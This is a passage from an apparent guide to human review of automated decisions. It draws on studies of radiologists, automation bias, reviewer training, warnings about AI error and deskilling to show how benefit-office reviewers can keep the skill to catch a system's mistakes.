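First impressions are also unstable. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, showed 39 readers the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. Only 13 readers agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.6 or better, the usual minimum for research on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between readers was 0.31. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that a radiologist who has no bad feeling about an image should keep searching. A reviewer of claims could sensibly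 adopt the same rule, using unease as a reason to look harder but never stopping just because a claim feels fine.

### What the labels leave out

Developers usually test an AI tool against labels, the answers experts have recorded for a set of cases. If part of the experts' skill is tacit, the labels may not capture that part. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes an 11-month study of a US radiology department whose managers, themselves radiologists, were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. The developers reported high accuracy. For example, a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray scored 0.989 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

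All five tools did worse than the managers expected when the department tried them on its own cases. One tool meant to outline brain tumours included part of the scalp. To find out why, the managers examined how experts had produced the labels. For a breast cancer tool, the radiologists had judged each mammogram without seeing the woman's earlier ones, so that they and the AI would have the same information. In ordinary practice, a radiologist who skipped that comparison would commit malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues call the recorded answers "know-what" and the practices experts use to reach a sound answer "know-how".

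The managers also began to doubt their own labels. When they projected one of their tumour outlines on a screen, they disagreed about how to draw it, and found that their field had several standards with different results. One manager admitted having no idea how good the department's experts were at judging bone age. This also weakens the case against the tools, because the department had mostly measured them against its own radiologists' opinions. A poor score could mean that the tool was wrong, or only that it followed a different standard.

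For an organisation setting up review, a developer's accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how the system compares with a reviewer who has the whole file. A test that gives caseworkers only the system's inputs would have the same flaw as the mammogram labels, because it would withhold the letters and telephone calls they normally use.

### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Klein admired experts' intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its failures. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. The two men expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition.

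The first is an environment with regular cues, meaning that things a person could observe are reliably related to what happens next. For example, there are usually some signs before a burning building collapses. The second is enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is not a substitute for either, because a wrong intuition can feel just like a right one.

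Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease.

A mammogram reader meets the first condition, as the glance experiments show, but the second is harder to judge. The 22 British readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* read an average of 6,000 examinations a year. At a prevalence of 0.3%, only about 18 of those would contain cancer, so a reader gets far more practice with healthy breasts than with diseased ones. If the reader recalls a woman, further tests soon show whether the suspicion was right. If the reader misses a cancer, it may take a year or more to come to light, and the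 reader learns from it only if someone goes back to the old image, as the radiologists did in *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*. A reader's sense that something is wrong is therefore better trained than the sense that a mammogram is normal.

Suppose a fraud-alert analyst at a bank phones customers about suspicious card payments. Customers answer quickly and usually clearly, but the analyst calls only about payments that already look suspicious, and hears nothing more about the alerts they close unless a customer later complains. The cues are also less regular than in a mammogram, because fraudsters change their methods once banks detect them. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors who are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but may be much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. The example comes from a colleague's remark, not a study, but it illustrates their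 wider point that a person can be skilled at one part of a job and unskilled at another.

A reviewer of benefit refusals who never learns the outcome fails the second condition for much of the work, though not for questions that a rule can settle. For example, a reviewer who suspects that the system has miscounted back pay can check the rule within minutes. There may also be reliable signs of whether a claimant is telling the truth about living alone, but a reviewer who never finds out who was honest cannot learn them. Appeals reveal only a few outcomes, so ten years of such work would mainly teach the reviewer which decisions colleagues accept.

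This may be why years on the bench did not predict which bail judges did well. Kahneman and Klein cite an earlier review which found that experienced court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly, while accountants and insurance analysts showed expertise. They do not say how regular the cues must be or how much feedback is enough, so the conditions are more useful for ruling out skilled intuition than for confirming it.

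### Getting tacit knowledge into words

Experts often cannot explain how they do their work when asked. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. After nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, researchers turned them into a course for new staff.

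In a benefit office, the interviewer could ask a reviewer to choose a refusal they had overturned but a newer colleague would have confirmed. The reviewer first tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then goes back through it and, at each point where the reviewer's opinion changed, asks what was on the screen, what the reviewer had expected to see and what a newcomer would have missed. For the hotel worker with the back pay, the reviewer might at first say only that 1,520 "felt high". Further questions might reveal that the worker's pay had been 1,180 in each of the previous three months. The office can then give everyone a written instruction to compare the month's pay with that of earlier months.

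Interviews of this kind also show where experts are unsure. In *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, clinicians who treat injured people before they reach hospital described visible signs of bleeding that they could not quantify. Their decisions were difficult partly because they received incomplete feedback.

People cannot reliably report why they made a decision, so a cue that a reviewer describes in an interview is only a hypothesis. The office can test whether a sudden jump in pay is a useful cue by pulling past refusals that show one and counting how many were wrong.

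In a think-aloud session, reviewers say whatever comes to mind as they work through a file, while a colleague listens and says little beyond "keep talking". The colleague avoids asking for reasons because that tends to change how people think. The method shows which documents a reviewer opens first and which they skip, details that people tend to forget in an interview. It reveals little about impressions that form in half a second, and it slows the work down, so it suits a few chosen files outside the daily caseload.

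Disagreements reveal standards that people did not know they held. The radiologists who argued over the tumour outline discovered that they had been following different standards. To bring out such differences, two reviewers can decide the same 20 cases separately, then discuss only those where they differ. They should record their decisions before they talk, or the junior one may adopt the senior one's view. The reviewers can still agree on a wrong answer, so the office has to check the result against a rule or an outcome where there is one.

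### Prejudice and the record

Critics of expert judgement rightly worry that the word "judgement" can cover for prejudice, and that nobody can audit a feeling. The weaker bail judges reported giving weight to race. Kahneman and Klein note that baseball scouts with years of experience were swayed by how a player looked, and that lending became fairer when algorithms replaced loan officers' impressions. Goodwin's best-known example of professional vision is the trial of the Los Angeles police officers filmed beating Rodney King. A police expert for the defence took the jury through the video frame by frame and presented small movements of King's body as signs of aggression. The expert persuaded jurors to see a man on the ground as a threat, using the same kind of professional authority that helps a trainee see a post hole.

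But a judgement can have a track record even when the reviewer can't explain it. We can count how often a radiologist is right about cancer without knowing how the radiologist senses it. Suppose the fraud analyst notes each hunch before making the call. Of 100 alerts pursued on a hunch alone, 40 turn out to be fraud, compared with 10 in 100 alerts picked at random, so the hunches have some value. But 60 of the 100 concerned customers with foreign-sounding names, and only 12 of those were fraud, compared with 28 of the other 40. The analyst appears to need much less evidence before suspecting customers with foreign-sounding names. A written justification might have hidden this by mentioning only amounts and times. The bank would also have to investigate a random sample of the alerts that the analyst closed, or the record would leave out the fraud the analyst missed.

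Where nobody learns the outcome, an office can still test for consistency. It can give a reviewer the same file twice, some months apart, or give two reviewers files that are identical except for the claimant's name. Inconsistency alone makes judgments less accurate. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, who built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality test scores. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians themselves, because a model always gives the same diagnosis for the same scores. However, a reviewer can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. Reviewers who share a prejudice will agree with one another, and changing the name exposes only the prejudices that someone thought to test.

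The office can also create outcomes by fully investigating a random sample of confirmed refusals, with calls to the claimant and the employer. This gives reviewers a track record on questions of fact, such as what someone earned. Whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment depends on a standard that tribunals and colleagues apply, not on a fact that an investigation could uncover. A reviewer's record on that question measures agreement with them, and the reviewer has to give reasons that someone else can dispute. A hunch is still enough reason to reopen the file, but the decision should then rest on a document or rule that the reviewer can name.

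## Training reviewers through supervised practice

A caseworker who has read every rule on back pay may still miss it on a payslip. New reviewers learn to notice such details mostly from experienced ones, so an organisation has to plan work for them to do together.

### Learning beside experts

The best-known account of apprenticeship is *Situated Learning* (1991), by the anthropologist Jean Lave and the learning theorist Etienne Wenger. They compared five groups, including tailors in Liberia, midwives in Mexico and butchers in American supermarkets, and concluded that newcomers learn mainly by taking part in the group's work. They called this legitimate peripheral participation. Newcomers have a recognised place in the group and do real work, but their tasks are short and simple, and their mistakes do little harm. As they become more skilled, they take on more of the work and the responsibility.

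The tailors' apprentices learned to make clothes in reverse order. They began by ironing finished garments, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then learned to sew the pieces together, and finally to cut the cloth. Handling finished trousers showed them what they were working towards, and sewing the pieces showed them why the cutter had shaped them that way. Leaving cutting until last also saves cloth, since a wrong cut wastes it, while a badly sewn button can be resewn.

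Some of the butchers' apprentices learned far less because they had no access to the skilled part of the work. Managers kept them at the machine that wrapped the meat, and in one store they could not even see the experienced butchers cutting.

In a benefit office, a new reviewer could start by checking letters that a language model drafted against the correspondence log before a colleague approves them. The check is useful because it catches sentences the model made up, and the colleague remains responsible for the decision. While doing this work, the new reviewer reads dozens of finished decisions and can ask about them.

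Trainees also pick up a group's bad habits. If the experienced reviewers approve nearly everything, a trainee will learn to do the same and will fit in well. Trainees therefore also need cases whose right answer does not depend on what their colleagues think.

### A programme in five steps

Trainees first decide cases without seeing what the system proposed. The office gives them closed files with known answers, and for each one they write down a decision, the rule behind it and the document that supports it. This teaches them the subject and gives them their own answers to compare with the system's later. The supervisor should read the reasons as well as the answers. A trainee who grants the hotel worker's claim because she seems honest has the right answer but has not learned the rule on back pay. Trainees are ready to move on when they get nearly all of the last 20 files right for the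 right reasons.

Next, the trainee watches an experienced reviewer think aloud while working through real cases. The trainee learns which documents to open first, what an ordinary payslip looks like and when to telephone the claimant. A trainee can watch without learning anything, so the supervisor stops now and then to ask what they would check next and what they expect to find. The trainee's answers show whether they have begun to see the file as the reviewer does.

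The trainee needs a briefing on the system before the third step. The EDPS recommends that training cover how the system works, a sample of its failures and how to respond to the common ones, and how to approve or reject an output. It should also cover whether wrong approvals or wrong objections do more harm. Where decisions involve discretion, reviewers need criteria for a good decision.

The trainee and an experienced reviewer then review the same cases separately, record their decisions, and discuss any disagreements. The cases now include the system's proposals, some of them wrong, and the trainee records an answer before and after seeing each proposal. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 second-year medical students answer a diagnostic case before and after using an AI chatbot, following a lecture on what AI can and cannot do.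 The students' accuracy rose overall. It improved for 65 of them and got worse for 26, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved. A supervisor who has both answers can show the trainee which changes made the answers worse.

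Paired review also shows whether a trainee is getting better at telling wrong decisions from right ones or is just objecting more often. Suppose that 10 of 40 proposals are wrong, and the trainee objects to six of those and to nine of the 30 right ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.8. Two weeks later, on a similar set, the trainee objects to eight wrong proposals and 15 right ones. The detection rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but sensitivity is still about 0.8 because the trainee has only lowered the threshold for objecting. If the trainee had instead objected to eight wrong proposals and three right ones, sensitivity would be 2.1, indicating that the trainee had become better at telling them apart. With only ten wrong proposals in a set, the supervisor should wait for several sets before drawing conclusions.

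In the fourth step the trainee works alone, on easy cases first and then on hard ones. An easy case has a complete file and depends on one rule, while a hard one may have missing papers or documents that contradict each other. The office should not sort cases by the system's confidence score, since the score can be high when the decision is wrong. The supervisor rechecks every decision at first and later checks a random sample. Working alone teaches trainees to judge when they need help, and the supervisor can assess this from the cases they refer to someone else. Trainees who never ask for help with a hard case are probably missing something. If they ask about every easy case, they are not ready for hard ones.

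Finally, the trainee takes a test before signing off decisions without supervision. It uses unfamiliar files, some with right proposals and some with wrong ones, and covers every kind of error on the office's list. The office sets pass marks for the detection rate and the false alarm rate in advance. If the test is short, too many people pass by luck. For example, if the pass mark is catching 16 of 20 wrong decisions, a trainee who catches 70% of errors in the long run has about a 24% chance of reaching it. With 60 wrong decisions and a pass mark of 48, the chance falls to about 6%.

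The test should have reviewers carry out an override as well as recommend one. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Polish public employment offices had the authority to change an algorithm's classification of job seekers. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

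### Meeting the system's failures

In experiments from around 2010, training that exposed people to an automated system's failures reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Still, researchers have long doubted that training can do much about the bias, and a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent it.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

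In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the first group had now experienced a failure themselves and did about as well as the second, with 22% overlooking the fault compared with 18%.

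The last failure in the test was a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training did no better than the rest. They had learned to distrust the aid when it raised no alarm, but they still trusted its diagnoses. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when no alarm sounded. Training has to include each kind of failure, because a benefit reviewer who has practised only on wrong refusals may likewise go on trusting the system when it lets a faulty claim through without a flag.

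Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (*Misuse of automation*, 2010) used a similar simulator with 88 students. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose seven faults by hand, and only those who passed a 45-minute test went on to work with the aid. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of them, and at the end of the session it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44.

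Far fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis in this experiment than in the 2008 one, even among those who had not experienced a failure. Passing a test of unaided skill may have helped, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. Both gave students the final test within hours of the earlier failure, so they cannot show how long the lesson lasts or how often trained staff would need refresher practice.

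Courses about AI are a weaker form of preparation. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of automation bias in physicians who use ChatGPT. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 physicians, who diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained serious errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases where they appeared, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

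The physicians could choose whether to use the advice, and about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, but it showed that physicians still made many errors after 20 hours of general teaching.

### What a warning can do

An office might hope to save time by just warning reviewers that the system makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants classified tissue images for an invented disease by judging whether each had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 images and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of the 60. The participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

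| Experiment | What participants heard about the AI | Errors on the type the AI got wrong, with the AI on | Errors on the same type, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Third (243 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
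| Third | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the difference between stating the AI's error rate and stating its success rate was not statistically significant, though the results seem to favour stating the error rate. The group told "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group told nothing, but only in the second half of the work with the AI. The group told nothing still followed the AI, even though its members estimated that it had been wrong 22% of the time, which was closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate.

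In the second experiment, a general warning reduced errors from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on. In the third, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on, and people without AI did far better than both groups that had it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still kept people from repeating the AI's mistake later, because once the AI was off, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the third experiment supports that conclusion only weakly.

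A general warning takes little effort, so an office may as well give one, but it would be a mistake to count it as training. Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with serious errors in three. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three different language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The trial tested both aids together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An error that all three rating models shared would presumably get a green light, so physicians would still need to recognise it themselves.

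### Feedback on practice cases

Trainees learn from a failure only if they find out that it was one. Bahner and colleagues had students write down each fault they noticed and went through the list with them after every 20 minutes of training. Useful feedback gives a reviewer the right decision, the evidence that settles it and the location of that evidence in the file. It also covers correct proposals that the trainee objected to.

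The supervisor then has to find out why the trainee went wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues recorded which readings each student opened before accepting the final diagnosis, and afterwards asked what those readings had shown. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them seem to have taken in little of the evidence, and one apparently saw that it contradicted the diagnosis and followed the aid anyway.

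These mistakes look the same in a table of results, but trainees need different help with each. A trainee who never opened the payslip needs a fixed routine for checking files. A trainee who opened the payslip but didn't take it in could write down each month's pay before looking at the system's figure. A trainee who saw the back pay but assumed the system had allowed for it needs to learn how often the system doesn't, and that managers will support an override.

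Feedback can do harm if it covers only some decisions. If a supervisor checks every objection a trainee makes but none of the approvals, the trainee hears about every false alarm but never about a missed error. The sensible response is to object less. To prevent this, the supervisor has to check a random sample of approvals too.

Many practice cases have no certain answer because they depend on judgement, such as whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment. The office can ask three experienced reviewers to decide such a case separately before any trainee sees it. If they agree, the trainee gets their answer and their reasons. If they disagree, the trainee should hear both sides, and the office should leave the case out of the final test.

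When the correct answer to a case comes late, the office needs to keep the trainee's original notes, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. If a tribunal reverses a trainee's decision eight months later, the trainee will learn more from what they wrote at the time than from what they recall.

### British breast screening

Mammogram readers in Britain learn through practice on real cases, test sets and delayed feedback. The NHS breast screening programme expects each reader to read mammograms from at least 5,000 women a year. Two readers normally judge each woman's images, and a trainee can add a further opinion that does not affect the woman's care.

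British screening finds cancer in roughly eight or nine of every 1,000 women, more than in North America, partly because British women are usually invited only every three years. At that rate, 5,000 women a year include about 40 to 45 with cancer, or less than one a week.

Readers make up for some of this shortage of cancers with PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), a scheme in which they read a test set of 60 difficult cases twice a year. Each set has a far higher share of cancers than ordinary screening. Readers mark anything suspicious and decide whether the woman should come back for more tests. Afterwards they can compare their answers with the known results and an expert panel's opinion, and their scores with other readers' anonymous scores. A reader who keeps missing one kind of abnormality can discover this in an afternoon instead of after several years.

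The sets are an imperfect measure of everyday work. Readers know they are being tested and that the sets contain many cancers, so they may look harder and object more readily than usual. Mixing test cases into daily work avoids this, because readers do not know which cases are tests.

When a woman develops cancer between screenings, radiologists in the programme re-examine her last mammogram and grade the original reading as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. The middle grade is useful for training because it lets a unit discuss a faint sign, which most readers would have missed, without treating the original reader as negligent.

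Each reviewer in a benefit office sees about five wrong proposals a day, and so sees as many errors in eight or nine working days as a breast-screening reader sees cancers in a year. But nobody tells the reviewers which proposals were wrong. A minimum caseload would do little for them. They would gain more from working through a test set twice a year and from re-examining every approval that a tribunal later reversed.

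### When learners have nothing to do

Supervised practice depends on experts leaving some of the work to learners, and automation can remove the experts' reason to do so. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes two years of watching surgeons and surgical trainees at 18 leading US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee operates. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls all the instruments from a console and can do the whole procedure alone. Beane describes one trainee who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour operation. If she made a mistake, the senior surgeon could take back control by tapping a screen.

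The senior surgeons knew that trainees needed practice, but they also knew that trainees were slower and made more mistakes, so they had good reason, for the patient's sake, not to hand over the operation. Hospitals had also added robotic surgery to the curriculum without adding enough training time, and many trainees mastered neither robotic nor conventional surgery.

A few trainees became expert anyway, often by bending the rules. Some urology trainees arranged to work in departments where the senior surgeons had less experience with the robot and were more willing to let them operate. Others took their questions to the technicians who prepare patients and instruments, who had watched thousands of operations from beside the table. Trainees also recorded expert operations and learned by labelling each phase and each thing that went wrong.

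Beane does not recommend copying all of these methods. A senior surgeon who knows the robot less well is also less able to notice a trainee's mistakes, and the patient bears the risk. The fieldwork also cannot show that the methods made the trainees expert, because those who sought out practice may have been the most motivated to begin with. The recordings and the technicians' coaching are easier to adopt openly, and a review team could build a similar library of annotated cases.

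Beane also reports Callen Anthony's study of an investment bank. The bank had junior analysts pull reports from automated systems and pass them to senior partners, who interpreted them. One group ignored this arrangement, and its juniors and partners worked through the analysis together. This was slower, and some mistakes were hard to catch. But the juniors learned how a valuation works from start to finish. The group also discovered that different software packages could value the same company billions of dollars apart, which juniors who only passed on reports were in no position to notice.

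If a benefit office's automated system settles the simple claims and leaves people only the difficult ones, trainees have no easy cases to start on. The office can reserve some simple claims for trainees to decide by hand under supervision, though those claims will take longer.

### Who pays for the training

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026), the economist Enrique Ide models what happens to expertise across an economy when machines take over beginners' tasks. In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's level of skill. Production also requires routine tasks, some of which machines can do instead of novices.

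Novices would accept low wages to work for the best experts, because they will earn more later. They may even be willing to pay for the place, but they have no savings and cannot borrow, because a bank cannot verify that they have acquired tacit knowledge and cannot repossess it. Their wages therefore cannot fall below zero, and the most they can offer in return for training is unpaid work.

When machines take over more of the routine tasks, output rises at once. But the best experts then need fewer novices for each piece of work, so some novices move to less skilled experts. Those novices learn less, and a generation later they pass on less. Growth can slow even if as many novices have jobs as before, because fewer of them learn from the best.

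If automation also saves experts time, each of them could offset some of the lost places by running more projects and taking on novices for all of them. Suppose an expert used to run one project with six novices, and each project now needs only two. The expert would have to run more than three projects to train more novices than before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the loss of places better than this gain, but notes that there is little direct evidence on where displaced novices go. The basic model also assumes that every routine task gives a novice equal access to the expert's knowledge, which hardly holds for tasks such as wrapping meat.

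The model helps explain why senior surgeons and bank partners do not solve the problem themselves. A training place is worth a lot to the novice later on, but the expert who provides it receives little of that value, and gets less in return once a machine can do the novice's tasks. If the places are to survive, someone else has to cover part of the cost, and for reviewers that will usually be the employer.

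Supervised practice can take more staff time than expected. Suppose a trainee and an experienced reviewer at the benefit office spend an afternoon on 40 files, at six minutes a file including discussion. That takes eight hours of staff time. At the usual 2.4 minutes a case, the office could have reviewed 200 cases in those hours, so it completes 160 fewer reviews. The trainee may also leave for another employer after training, which gives any single office a reason to let others do the training. A benefit agency with many offices can reduce that problem by paying for trainees centrally, since a reviewer who moves between its offices still checks its decisions.

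## Maintaining skill when the system does the routine work

Once trained, a reviewer spends most of the day reading decisions the system has already made, and rarely decides a case from the beginning. Bainbridge expected skill to fade in such a job, a loss researchers call deskilling. An organisation that relies on reviewers needs to know which skills fade and how much practice would keep them.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

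The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Both kinds of examination continued after the tool arrived because the centres were taking part in a trial, with the tool on during some days and off during others.

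Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. Nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, and the two groups may have differed. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. The researchers had no record of how long each doctor took to inspect the bowel, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important omission. The doctors also knew when the tool was off,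 so they may have tried less hard then without having lost any ability.

Adenoma detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, which would also happen if their earlier results had been partly good luck. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, lower than before the tool arrived, though the difference was not statistically significant. A change in patients or workload would explain a fall both with and without the AI at least as well as lost skill would. Budzyń and colleagues found that the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

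Sánchez searched the medical literature for direct evidence of deskilling by AI and found only this study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues have since looked for the same effect in a Norwegian trial and not found it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Without it, their results did not differ significantly from their starting rate, so they had apparently neither lost skill nor learned from the tool.

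The experienced doctors' results are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. But the two studies measured different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to a benefit office, because its reviewers use the system every day and so are more like the Polish doctors.

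Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady after the tool arrived and the doctors who found the most adenomas kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to the AI, which could hide a loss of skill.

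### Skills that fade and skills that last

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures.

Airline pilots fly often, but automated systems do much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away different automated systems in turn (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*). The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and steer by hand, though only two reported practising this without any automated guidance.

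The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which none of them had practised recently. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Most could operate the older navigation equipment, but they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

The researchers also made an altimeter give false readings and disabled the usual warning. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 visibly checked the other altimeters, which were working. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. This part of the experiment most resembles a reviewer's work. A reviewer out of practice might similarly notice that the hotel worker's 1,520 looks high but confirm the refusal without opening her earlier payslips.

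Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots lose their skills when they let their minds wander instead of following what the automation is doing. However, the wandering thoughts could also have caused the errors by distracting pilots during the test. The study did not test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

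Reviewers also have to learn new rules after their training ends, and relying on AI may interfere with that. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks that used a programming library (a set of ready-made code) that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill that reviewers of AI-written code need. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

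Seven people in the AI group who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65% on the quiz, almost as much as the people without AI. Four who had the assistant write everything averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code averaged 24%. These groups are very small, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have preferred to ask about concepts. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered months later.

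If a benefit office changes its rule on back pay and the system applies the new rule from the first day, the office's reviewers will see the rule applied hundreds of times but may never have to apply it themselves.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

Suppose the office buys a second tool, a checker, that scores how likely each of the system's proposals is to be wrong. Reviewers see the score along with the file. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models how an organisation with such a checker would treat its reviewers' skill.

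In Gan and Gan's model, the square of the reviewers' sensitivity is the sum of what untrained people could see in the file, what the reviewers' skill adds, and what the checker adds. In their numerical illustration, the untrained part is 0.25 and the false alarm rate stays at 5%, so the total determines what share of the errors the reviewers catch.

Extra skill makes less difference when the checker is strong. For reviewers whose skill adds 0.5, one more unit of skill raises the detection rate from 53% to 64% with a weak checker that adds 2.25, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong checker that adds 16.

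Skill also fades, by 15% each period in the illustration, unless the organisation pays for training or has people do some of the routine work themselves as practice. The organisation weighs the cost of this training or practice against the harm from missed errors, including those it would miss if the checker failed. Extra skill achieves little while a strong checker is working, so the organisation maintains less of it. The table gives the results after the checker has worked for a long time without interruption.

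| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Reviewers' skill | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation with invented costs and rates, and no organisation has measured them in practice. They show that a sensible organisation could end up with weak reviewers even if it foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors. Over the long run, the simulated organisation misses 8.8% of errors with the strong checker and 15.0% with the weak one, so it is right to prefer the strong one. It does worse with the strong checker only while the checker is down, when it misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0%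 with the weak one.

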